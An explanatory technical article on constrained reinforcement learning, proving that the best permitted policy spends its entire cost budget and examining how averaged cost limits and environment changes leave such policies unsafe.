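# Why optimal policies in safe reinforcement learning can be unsafe, and how they behave when the environment changes

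## Constrained reinforcement learning and what it counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models. A program that maximises reward alone will do any amount of harm that the reward leaves out, if that raises the reward. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to prevent this. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines its goal as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints during training and deployment.

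Researchers disagree about what "safe" should mean. Gu, Yang and colleagues list five definitions in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, one of which requires only that the program never enter a situation it cannot get out of. Under the usual working definition, a policy is safe if its expected total cost, a measure of harm, stays at or below a limit the designer has chosen. Wachi, Shen and Sui describe seven common forms of constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and call this one of the most popular.

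### The decision problem

The underlying model is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state $s$, which for a delivery car might include its position, its speed and the positions of nearby vehicles. The program picks an action $a$, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. Transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance of each possible next state $s'$. They capture how the world responds to the action, which depends on factors such as the grip of the tyres, the weight of the load and the habits of other drivers. A starting distribution $\mu$ gives the chance of beginning in each state. Training produces a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

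Each step brings a reward $r(s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% of its face value. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number at each step, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a cost budget $d$. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

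The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost is at most $d$. Both expectations average over the starting states, the policy's random choices and the environment's random responses. A problem may also have several costs, each with its own limit.

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) set out the theory that the field still uses. The book considers a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay, low loss and high throughput in a network. Its central device is the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so linear programming can find an exact optimum when the states are few and the transition probabilities are known. The best policy may have to randomise between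 actions. Robots and cars have too many states for linear programming, so their policies are usually neural networks that training improves step by step.

### Why cost stays apart from reward

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a car that must arrive quickly without colliding. Suppose the designer trains the car to maximize a reward for each completed trip minus a penalty for each collision, with the penalty fixed before training. If the reward per trip is high enough, reckless driving can score highest. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the penalty until the car meets that rate.

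*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the paper behind that announcement, adds that designers can't work out in advance which penalty will produce a desired level of safety, so they have to train a policy and check. Small errors in the penalty can have serious effects. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a narrower safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the resulting policies incurred massive costs, while with a penalty of 5 they avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward.

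Separating the cost from the reward does not settle what the cost should measure. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that a badly designed cost function yields an unsafe policy just as a badly designed reward does, so constraints only move the problem from the reward to the cost. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They conjecture that a cost for striking people would transfer between jobs more easily than a reward for assembling widgets.

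Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that the budget marks this point. This is reasonable if the cost in use will equal the cost in training. If the cost may be higher in use, a policy well under the budget has a safety margin that a policy exactly at the budget lacks, but the CMDP's constraint does not distinguish between them.

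### Slack, active constraints and the price of cost

For example, suppose a delivery firm can drive its car in two ways. Careful driving completes 20 trips a day and causes 1 minor collision per 100 days, while fast driving completes 30 trips a day and causes 5 minor collisions per 100 days. The firm sets a budget of 3 collisions per 100 days and does not discount future trips or collisions.

A feasible policy is one whose expected cost is within the budget in the environment considered. Careful driving is feasible, and its slack (the budget minus its expected cost) is 2. Fast driving is infeasible. The firm can improve on careful driving by tossing a coin each morning to choose between the styles, which averages 25 trips a day and exactly 3 collisions per 100 days. With only these two styles to combine, the coin toss is the constrained optimum: a feasible policy that no other feasible policy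 beats on expected reward. It has no slack, so the constraint is called active. Fast driving is a tempting policy, which means that it earns more reward than the constrained optimum and therefore breaks the constraint. With a budget of 6, fast driving would be feasible and optimal, and the constraint would be inactive. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove for finite CMDPs that the constrained optimum has no slack whenever every policy that maximizes reward without the constraint is infeasible.

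The Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$, is a price per unit of cost that folds the constraint into the reward. For a given price, the program maximises

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

which is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. In the delivery example the critical price is 2.5 daily trips for each collision per 100 days. Below it fast driving scores higher, above it careful driving does, and at exactly 2.5 the two styles and every mixture of them tie. A fixed fine that is even slightly off therefore leads to one extreme or the other. The price is also the rate at which a looser budget buys reward: with a budget of 4, the firm could complete 27.5 trips a day. As Kushwaha and colleagues put it, a high multiplier at the optimum means that the policy sacrifices a lot of reward to reduce cost. By the same token, a small overspend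 would pay well.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) gives figures for a simpler problem of the same kind, in which a program chooses among ready-made controllers for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) as the drone's initial state and payload vary. The constraint sets a budget for average overshoot. Ignoring this constraint gives an average overshoot of about 2.0 cm, and the most cautious choice gives about 0.44 cm, so a budget above 2.0 cm has no effect and one below 0.44 cm is impossible to meet. Tightening the budget from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the loss of the best permitted policy from 0.116 to 0.292 and the multiplier from 0.11 to 6.04.

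### Two ways of searching for the optimum

Primal-dual training looks for the policy and the price together. PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues used as a baseline, combines this idea with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. The program runs the current policy and records reward and cost separately. From these records it estimates two advantages for each action: how much more reward, $A_r$, and how much more cost, $A_c$, the action brings than the policy's average in that state. It then makes actions with a high value of $A_r - \lambda A_c$ more likely, within limits that PPO sets on the size of each change. Finally it adjusts the price by the rule

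$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Overspending raises the price and slack lowers it. Since the price reacts only after the cost has moved, training can swing between overspending and excessive caution. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this instability a broadly recognised problem, even with a single multiplier. One remedy it describes is a proportional-integral-derivative controller, which responds to the size of the overspend, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

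Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to feasible, as well as the final one. At each update, CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the change in the network's parameters and recomputes the multiplier. It takes the step with the highest approximate reward that keeps the approximate cost within the budget and stays inside a trust region, a limit $\delta$ on how far the new policy's action probabilities may drift from the old ones. A line search shortens the step if the sampled data show a violation. When no step in the region satisfies the constraint, CPO takes a step chosen only to lower cost.

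Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact version of this update can exceed the budget by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. This bound is loose, allowing an excess of about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$ when $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. They therefore recommend a factor of safety and, in most of their experiments, constrain the original cost plus the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

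It is unclear whether CPO or primal-dual training respects the cost limit better, even in the training environment. In the 2017 experiments, CPO brought the constrained cost almost directly to the limit, while primal-dual training frequently over- or under-corrected. Ray and colleagues found the opposite on 18 simulated tasks, where a robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step with an unsafe interaction and the budget is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. On a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1 for both reward and violation, PPO-Lagrangian finished with a violation of 0.026 and a reward of 0.24, and CPO with a violation of 0.593 and a reward of 0.784. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's result to approximation errors on harder tasks. They also left out the learned failure predictor behind CPO's factor of safety, which may explain part of the gap. In one comparison, *SteinGate* (2026) reports that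 PPO-Lagrangian stayed above the cost limit and CPO ran close to it or above it.

A policy can therefore exceed its cost budget in use because training never brought it under budget. Any experiment on a changed environment needs a baseline measurement of cost in the nominal environment, where the policy was trained.

### What can change between training and deployment

The expected cost $J_c$ depends on the policy, the transition probabilities and the starting distribution, so a policy that is feasible in a simulator can be infeasible on a road. Research has mostly treated this issue separately from constraints. Kushwaha and colleagues, for example, class robust reinforcement learning, which handles uncertainty about the model, as a different problem from constrained reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "safety good in sim, bad in deployment" among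 the common failures of safe reinforcement learning and gives missing disturbances or model uncertainty as the likely cause.

A change in dynamics alters the transition probabilities. For example, a heavier load lengthens the car's braking distance, so braking equally hard from the same speed leads to a collision more often.

A change in starting states alters where the system begins but not the physics. Suppose the car starts 90% of its days in a suburb, where its policy causes 1 collision per 100 days, and 10% in a city centre, where it causes 21 per 100 days. The average is 3 collisions per 100 days, the most the budget allows. If the firm wins more city customers and the share of city starts rises to 20%, the average becomes 5, even though the car drives the same way in each place as before.

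A change in observations alters the policy's input. If dirt on a range sensor makes a pedestrian seem farther away than they are, the policy picks an action that suits the wrong state. The CMDP defined above has no term for such errors, because its policy receives the true state. Researchers can also create these errors on purpose. *TCRL* (2026) describes a procedure that shifts the state reading step by step, within a fixed distance of the true one, to lower the estimated value of the action the policy takes in response.

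Random variation during training is different from a change in the environment. The Safety Gym environments rearrange their obstacles at the start of every episode, but the standard benchmark scores a policy on layouts from the same distribution it trained on, so the variation is part of the nominal environment. The same distinctions apply to language models. Wachi and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, a method that balances the helpfulness of a model's answers against their harmfulness. In that setting, a new group of users with different questions would amount to a change in starting states.

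Finding out why a trained car hit something requires answering three questions. The first is whether the constraint describes safety. A budget of 3 collisions per 100 days permits collisions, and a policy that causes them at that rate is working as specified. The second is whether the optimal policy leaves any slack under the budget. The coin-tossing firm has none, while careful driving has a slack of 2. The third is whether the policy remains feasible when the environment changes. A policy that was feasible in training remains so if and only if the change raises its expected cost by no more than its slack.

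## Proof that the best permitted policy spends its whole cost budget

In the delivery example, the firm did best with a coin toss that used up its collision budget exactly. Fan and colleagues prove that the optimum uses up the budget in every finite CMDP where the constraint matters. Their boundary theorem covers CMDPs with finitely many states and actions, and all stationary policies, meaning policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. It has two conditions: at least one policy is feasible, and no policy that maximises reward without the constraint is feasible. Every constrained optimum $\pi^*$ then satisfies

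$$J_c(\pi^*) = d.$$

If several policies tie for best, none of them has any slack.

### A courier with two routes

Suppose a courier robot chooses between two routes for each delivery. The short route earns a reward of 10 and leads to a collision with probability 0.20. The long route earns 6 and never leads to a collision. The budget is 0.05 expected collisions per delivery. Each delivery involves a single decision, so discounting has no effect.

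Always taking the short route gives the highest expected reward, but its cost is four times the budget. Always taking the long route is feasible. Both conditions of the theorem therefore hold. If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$, its expected reward is $6 + 4p$ and its expected cost is $0.20p$. The budget limits $p$ to at most 0.25, and reward rises with $p$, so the best permitted policy takes the short route a quarter of the time. Its expected reward is 7, and its expected cost is exactly the budget of 0.05 collisions per delivery, or one collision in every 20 deliveries on average.

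### The proof

The proof describes each policy by its occupancy measure. If $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the system is in state $s$ at step $t$ and the policy takes action $a$, the discounted share of time spent on that pair is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\big[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\big].$$

Reward and cost are both linear in these shares:

$$J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

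If one occupancy measure is halfway between two others, its reward and cost are therefore halfway between theirs.

The set of all occupancy measures is also convex, which means that any weighted average of two of them is another. The reason is that a table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure exactly when it satisfies a balance equation for each state, which Kushwaha and colleagues give as

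$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

The left side is the share of time spent in state $s$. The right side adds up the two ways of getting there, by starting in $s$ or by arriving from another state-action pair. If two tables satisfy these linear equations, so does any weighted average of them. There is always a stationary policy with the averaged occupancy measure $\rho$, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$.

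Averaging occupancy measures is different from averaging action probabilities state by state. Suppose one policy drives fast through two successive junctions, another drives slowly through both, and the state records the car's speed. Under an even mixture of their occupancy measures, the car drives fast through both junctions half the time. Averaging their action probabilities amounts to tossing a separate coin at each junction, so the car drives fast through both only a quarter of the time. The formula above reproduces the even mixture, because it gives a policy that always stays fast after a fast first junction.

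With these two facts, the proof goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some constrained optimum $\pi^*$ has slack, so that $J_c(\pi^*) < d$. Let $\pi_r$ be any policy that maximises reward without the constraint. By assumption it is infeasible, so $J_c(\pi_r) > d$.
2. The policy $\pi_r$ earns strictly more than $\pi^*$. If they earned the same, $\pi^*$ would be a feasible policy that maximises reward without the constraint, and the theorem assumes that there is none.
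3. Form the mixture $(1-\alpha)\rho_{\pi^*} + \alpha\rho_{\pi_r}$ for some weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. By convexity, some policy has this occupancy measure. By linearity, it earns $(1-\alpha)J_r(\pi^*) + \alpha J_r(\pi_r)$, which is more than $J_r(\pi^*)$ for any positive $\alpha$.
4. The cost of the mixture is $(1-\alpha)J_c(\pi^*) + \alpha J_c(\pi_r)$. This stays within the budget as long as
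$$\alpha \le \frac{d - J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi_r) - J_c(\pi^*)}.$$
The numerator is the slack of $\pi^*$, which is positive by assumption, so some positive $\alpha$ meets this condition.
5. The mixture is therefore feasible and earns more than $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ was not a constrained optimum after all.

For example, suppose a proposed policy has the courier take the short route only 10% of the time. This earns 6.4 and costs 0.02, leaving a slack of 0.03. The limit on $\alpha$ is $0.03/0.18$, or one sixth. If the courier follows the proposed policy on five sixths of its deliveries and takes the short route on the rest, it takes the short route 25% of the time overall, earns 7 and spends the whole budget.

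### Tempting policies

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved an earlier form of this result in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They found no formal description of a tempting policy in the literature, so they introduced a definition. They call a problem tempting if it has at least one tempting policy.

Liu and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that every tempting policy, meaning one that earns more reward than the best feasible policy, breaks the constraint. If it didn't, it would be feasible, and no feasible policy can earn more than the best one. So if faulty sensor readings cause the optimal policy to earn more reward than it would with accurate readings, they must also push it over its cost budget. Liu and colleagues used this fact to design an attack on sensor readings.

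A finite CMDP is tempting exactly when it meets the second condition in the theorem of Fan and colleagues. If some unconstrained reward maximiser is feasible, it is also a constrained optimum and no policy can earn more, so the CMDP is not tempting. If none is feasible, every maximiser earns more than the constrained optimum, so the CMDP is tempting.

Liu and colleagues prove that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost exactly equal to the budget $d$ (Lemma 2). Their proof is for an enlarged set of policies, which can also remember an indicator that is either 0 or 1. They suppose that the optimal policy has an expected cost below $d$ and combine it with a tempting policy. A biased coin sets the indicator at the start of each episode. For the whole episode, the program follows the tempting policy if the indicator is 1 and the supposed optimum if it is 0. When the probability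 of a 1 equals the upper limit in step 4 above, the combination has an expected cost of exactly $d$ and earns more than the supposed optimum, which is a contradiction.

The memory allows a mixture of any two policies, even if no memoryless policy could reproduce it. In a finite CMDP the memory is unnecessary, because some stationary policy always has the mixture's occupancy measure. Liu and colleagues add that the enlarged set is not always needed in other cases either, because in most environments cost varies without gaps across the original policies, so one of them costs exactly $d$. This claim is weaker than the lemma, since a policy that costs exactly $d$ need not be the best feasible policy.

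### The multiplier as the price of a margin

With a price of $\lambda$ per expected collision, the courier's Lagrangian is

$$L(p,\lambda) = 6 + 4p - \lambda\,(0.20p - 0.05).$$

Switching from the long route to the short one adds 4 to the reward and $0.20\lambda$ to the collision penalty. These are equal when $\lambda = 4/0.20 = 20$, so the Lagrange multiplier is 20 units of reward per expected collision.

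The dual problem gives the same answer. For each multiplier $\lambda$, the best achievable value of the Lagrangian is the larger of $6 + 0.05\lambda$ (always taking the long route) and $10 - 0.15\lambda$ (always taking the short one). The first rises with $\lambda$ and the second falls, so the larger of the two is lowest where they cross, at $\lambda = 20$. Both equal 7 there, which is the reward of the constrained optimum. Kushwaha and colleagues call this agreement strong duality and state that it holds for finite CMDPs under mild conditions.

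Strong duality also extends the theorem to policies that are only close to optimal. At the optimal price $\lambda^*$, no policy's Lagrangian value can exceed $J_r(\pi^*)$. Rearranging this gives, for any feasible policy $\pi$ and any positive $\lambda^*$,

$$\text{slack of } \pi \;\le\; \frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi)}{\lambda^*}.$$

For example, a courier that earns at least 6.8 has a slack of at most $0.2/20 = 0.01$. When the multiplier is high, a policy with nearly the best reward has almost no safety margin.

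The performance lost by keeping a margin can vary greatly within one problem. In the drone problem from *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, a small extra margin reduces performance about 55 times as much at a budget of 0.5 cm as at a budget of 2 cm.

The optimal policy leaves no margin below the cost budget even when the multiplier is small. Suppose the short route earned 6.01 instead of 10. The multiplier would fall from 20 to 0.05, but the optimal policy would still take the short route a quarter of the time and have 0.05 expected collisions per delivery. It would earn 6.0025 on average, while always taking the long route would earn 6 with no collisions. The CMDP objective ranks the first policy above the second, however small the difference in reward.

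### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem does not apply when the constraint is inactive. With a budget of 0.25, the courier would always take the short route, leaving a slack of 0.05 and a multiplier of 0. Liu and colleagues exclude such problems because ordinary reinforcement learning can solve them without using the cost. The theorem can also fail to apply when the routes earn the same reward. If both earned 10 and the budget were 0.05, the long route would maximise reward within the budget, and so would every policy that took the short route at most a quarter of the time. The slack of these policies would range from 0 to 0.05, but the CMDP would not rank the safer ones higher.

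In some problems, though, the constraint is binding for almost any budget. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* describes one that limits discomfort, measured in kelvin-hours per day. The most cautious choice of controllers gives about 0.01 and the choice that ignores the constraint gives about 34.9, so the constraint is binding for every budget between those figures.

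The theorem also assumes that policies may randomise. The courier has only two deterministic policies, and the feasible one spends none of the budget. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) studies problems where the program sees only part of the state. It notes that adding a budget can leave a problem with no optimal deterministic policy, but that users in fields such as medical decision-making may still prefer a deterministic policy that earns less. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) illustrates why with a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Algorithms can efficiently find the best randomised policy under an expected-cost constraint, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial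 time. The paper proves that polynomial-time algorithms can find good approximations.

However, ruling out randomness does not guarantee a margin, because the best deterministic policy may leave no gap between its cost and the budget. For example, if the courier's state included a parcel number, the robot could take the short route whenever that number was divisible by four. With evenly distributed parcel numbers, this deterministic rule would use the whole budget.

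A third exception arises when the policy class is too small to contain the optimum. A neural network of a given size can represent only some policies, and the set of occupancy measures it can produce may not be convex. Suppose the courier's controller had only two settings, which took the short route 10% or 90% of the time. The best feasible setting would be 10%, with a slack of 0.03. Fan and colleagues show that the theorem still holds whenever the class contains a policy that achieves the true constrained optimum. The best policy in such a class has no slack, although training may still get stuck at a worse one.

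Finally, trained policies often miss the optimum. On six simulated tasks with a cost limit of 5, the standard policies that Liu and colleagues trained had average costs between 0 and 4.55 before any disturbance. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a navigation policy with a final cost of 23.3 ± 11.4 against a limit of 25, so the average was 1.7 below the limit, a small gap compared with the spread. Other policies exceed the budget. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both failed to find feasible policies for two simulated four-legged robots, and the final cost was up to 19 times the budget. The theorem therefore describes the policy that training is meant to find, and researchers have to measure how close a trained policy comes to it.

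### An algorithm that removes slack

Fan and colleagues treat unused budget as reward the policy could have earned. They point out that a policy well below the cost limit and one at the limit both satisfy the constraint, so checking feasibility does not show how much of the budget to use. Their algorithm, Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG), steers the cost towards the limit whether it is above or below it.

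BSPG uses two gradients. The reward gradient $g_r$ is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises reward fastest, and $g_c$ is the same for cost. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, each update moves the parameters in the direction

$$\Big(g_r - \frac{\langle g_r, g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c\Big) \;-\; k\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|},$$

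where $k$ is a positive constant. The first part is the reward gradient with its cost-raising or cost-lowering component removed, so a small step along it raises reward and leaves cost almost unchanged. The second part lowers the cost of a policy that is over budget and raises the cost of a policy that has slack.

The same update is a step along $g_r - \lambda_t g_c$, with an implied price of

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\langle g_r, g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2} + \frac{k\,(J_c(\pi) - d)}{\|g_c\|}.$$

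In the courier example, where the only parameter is $p$, the gradients are 4 and 0.20, so the first term is $4 \times 0.20/0.20^2 = 20$, the multiplier found above. Fan and colleagues prove that when the two gradients point partly in the same direction, spending a small amount of slack, or unused budget, raises reward by roughly that amount times the first term. The courier that takes the short route 10% of the time has a slack of 0.03, and spending it raises reward by exactly $0.03 \times 20 = 0.6$, from 6.4 to 7. They add that some policies with slack lose no reward by it, because their gradients do not point partly in the same direction.

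When the cost is below the limit $d$, PPO-Lagrangian stops responding to the gap once its Lagrange multiplier reaches zero, but BSPG keeps raising the cost. Fan and colleagues prove that BSPG's cost converges to $d$ from either side if the gradients are exact and change smoothly, the cost gradient never gets close to zero, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof does not assume that the constraint is active at the best policy. If the best policy's cost were below $d$, BSPG could move away from that policy and raise the cost without gaining any reward.

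Fan and colleagues compared BSPG with two other algorithms on SafetyPointGoal1-v0, a simulated navigation task from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. CRPO switches between raising reward and lowering cost depending on whether the policy meets the cost limit, and ESPO balances the reward and cost gradients. BSPG earned the highest reward and kept its cost near the limit, while CRPO and ESPO settled well below it. This supports the claim that leaving budget unused was reducing reward, but only on this task, and Fan and colleagues do not claim that the ranking would hold on others.

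They also scored each algorithm by the distance between its measured cost and the limit, with a smaller distance counting as better. A policy one unit over the limit therefore scores the same as a policy one unit under it. This makes sense for checking whether an algorithm reaches its target, but it is misleading as a measure of safety because it treats staying below the limit as the same kind of error as exceeding it.

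### Whether a policy at the limit is safe by definition

One objection is that spending the whole budget does no harm if the designer chose the budget well. If $d$ is the highest acceptable cost, a policy that costs exactly $d$ is acceptable, and a policy that costs less gives up reward without any benefit. This objection is consistent with Ray and colleagues, who argue that the budget marks a saturation point for safety.

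Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept a positive budget for things like battery use or wear, but argue that the budget for catastrophic failure should be zero because no amount of it is acceptable. The courier would then always take the long route and earn 6. A zero budget removes the harm that the constraint would otherwise permit, but it does not create slack. No policy can cost less than zero, so any increase in cost would still break the constraint.

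Even for harms where a positive budget makes sense, the objection holds only if the designer knows the cost exactly. If the short route's true collision probability is slightly above 0.20, the optimal courier is over its budget. The theorem uses the true expected cost, but training algorithms have to estimate it. BSPG does so by combining a neural network's predictions with a correction from recent data, and Fan and colleagues do not claim that this estimate is unbiased in general. If the estimate is too low, training the policy until the estimate reaches the limit leaves the true cost above the limit by the size of the error.

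Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe this problem in a different family of algorithms. The network that predicts cost can be off by a non-negligible amount on average, which shifts the threshold the algorithm actually applies. They subtract an estimate of this offset, but present the correction as a heuristic. They also note that Lagrangian training swings especially severely near the cost limit, so whether a policy from such a run exceeds the limit may depend on when training stopped.

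Optimisation can make estimation errors worse. Among policies that appear to be within budget, those whose cost is underestimated tend to get more reward because they actually incur more cost. A search for the highest reward therefore tends to favour them.

The designer can set the budget below the acceptable level of harm. With a budget of 0.04 instead of 0.05, the courier would take the short route 20% of the time, earn 6.8 and stay 0.01 below the acceptable level. The theorem still applies, since the new optimum spends all of the lower budget. A designer who wants a margin has to build it into the constraint, because an exact optimiser will use any slack that can increase reward.

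## Harms that a limit on average cost allows

A lower budget adds a margin, but the constraint still limits only the average cost. Even in its training environment, a policy can keep its expected cost within the budget and still be unsafe in the ordinary sense.

### Quiet days that pay for bad ones

Suppose the courier robot, which earns 10 on the short route with a 0.20 risk of collision and 6 on the long route with none, makes 20 deliveries a day. Its budget then allows one expected collision per day. Assume that the risk on each delivery is independent of the others, and consider two policies:

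- The spread policy takes the short route for the first five deliveries of every day and the long route for the rest.
- The bunched policy draws lots each morning. On one day in four it takes the short route for all 20 deliveries, and on the other days it always takes the long route.

Both policies take the short route five times a day on average, so both earn an average of 140 a day and cause an average of exactly one collision a day. Both are optimal solutions to the CMDP. But the spread policy can't cause more than five collisions in a day, and it causes five about once in 3,100 days. The bunched policy can cause up to 20, and it causes five or more on about 9% of days.

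Mixtures like the bunched policy are a normal part of the theory, and the proof by Liu and colleagues relies on one.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) calculates how much severe harm a limit on average harm allows. Let $Z \ge 0$ be the harm in one episode, $m$ the limit on its average, and $z$ a level of harm that the designer considers unacceptable. For any share $\alpha$ with $\alpha z < m$, some distribution of harm meets the limit even though the harm exceeds $z$ in a share $\alpha$ of episodes. The proof sets the harm slightly above $z$ in that share of episodes and at zero in the rest. For example, a limit of one collision per day on average allows ten collisions every tenth day if there are none on the other days.

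Limiting the average does give some protection, provided costs are never negative. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $m/z$ of episodes can have harm of $z$ or more, so no policy within the courier's budget can cause ten or more collisions on more than a tenth of days.

### Risk that depends on where the average starts

Expected cost also averages over starting states. The delivery car described earlier meets its limit of 3 collisions per 100 days on average, but people in the city centre face seven times that rate whenever the car starts there.

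The same thing can happen within an episode. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that low costs early on can offset high costs later. One of their examples is a robot that reaches a narrow passage near people. Its average risk from the moment of deployment may be low, but the people in the passage care about the risk from that point onward. Gan and Mandal therefore require, after every history $h$ that the policy can produce,

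$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, c(s_k,a_k) \;\Big|\; h\Big] \le \theta(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the current state and $\theta(s_t)$ is the limit for that state.

Setting separate cost limits for different states makes the problem harder, because the best policy may need to remember how it reached a state. In an example from Gan and Mandal, the system starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and then moves to $s_3$, where one action brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit is 0 from $s_1$ and 1 from $s_2$. A policy that looks only at the current state can never take this action, so it earns nothing. A policy with memory can take it after $s_2$ and earn $\gamma/2$ on average. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard. For policies with memory, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within a chosen $\epsilon$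 of the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen $\delta$.

Constraints on averages also conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, on which much of reinforcement learning relies. According to this principle, whatever an optimal policy does first, its remaining decisions are optimal for the state it has reached. This lets an algorithm solve a long problem one state at a time. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe, 2023) uses a counterexample from earlier work to show how the principle can fail.

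In the counterexample, the aim is to keep expenses low while the risk of ending in an unsafe state stays at or below 0.125. From state $i$, the system has a 50% chance of entering a region where the risk is 0.2 whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches state $j$, where action $a$ costs 20 units and has a risk of 0.05, while action $b$ costs 10 units and has a risk of 0.1. If the system starts in $j$, action $b$ is within the limit and cheaper. If it starts in $i$, action $b$ gives a total risk of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, which exceeds the limit, while action $a$ gives exactly 0.125. The right action in $j$ therefore depends on where the system started, even though a system in $j$ has already avoided the dangerous region.

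Misra and colleagues warn that algorithms based on Bellman's equations may therefore find policies that satisfy the constraint but are too cautious. They propose giving each state its own Lagrange multiplier and treating the choice of policy and multipliers as a two-player game. In the counterexample, the system can end up in one of several permanent conditions, such as "arrived" and "crashed". Many papers on constrained reinforcement learning assume that this can't happen.

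The counterexample also involves averaging. Half the time, the system runs a risk of 0.2, well over the limit, but the lower risk in $j$ keeps the average within the limit. A limit of 0.125 after every history would forbid this, but then no policy starting from $i$ would be feasible.

### Why a penalty does not repair this

A designer might drop the constraint and penalise the courier for each collision instead. With a penalty of 20, the courier's multiplier, both routes and every mixture of them score 6. Always taking the short route therefore scores as well as the constrained optimum, even though it uses four times the budget. With any other penalty, the optimal policy always takes the same route, as with the delivery car.

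*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) explains why, whenever the constrained optimum has to randomise, the penalised problem also has solutions that violate the constraint. Strong duality guarantees that, at the right penalty, at least one solution of the penalised problem is a constrained optimum, but not that all of them are. Without a constraint, a policy can randomise and remain optimal only if the actions it chooses between have equal value, so the right penalty has to give safe and unsafe actions equal value. In the paper's example, the constraint allows a system to choose a failing action with probability 0.1, but at the right penalty every probability from 0 to 1 scores the same, including certain failure. The paper concludes that penalties alone are ill-suited to problems that allow some risk.

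For problems that allow no risk, by contrast, Massiani and colleagues prove that any penalty above a finite threshold makes every optimal policy both safe and the best of the safe policies. With a budget of zero, the courier's threshold is 20, and any higher penalty makes the long route strictly better. In theory, a penalty that is larger than necessary does no harm, so the designer doesn't need to find the exact threshold.

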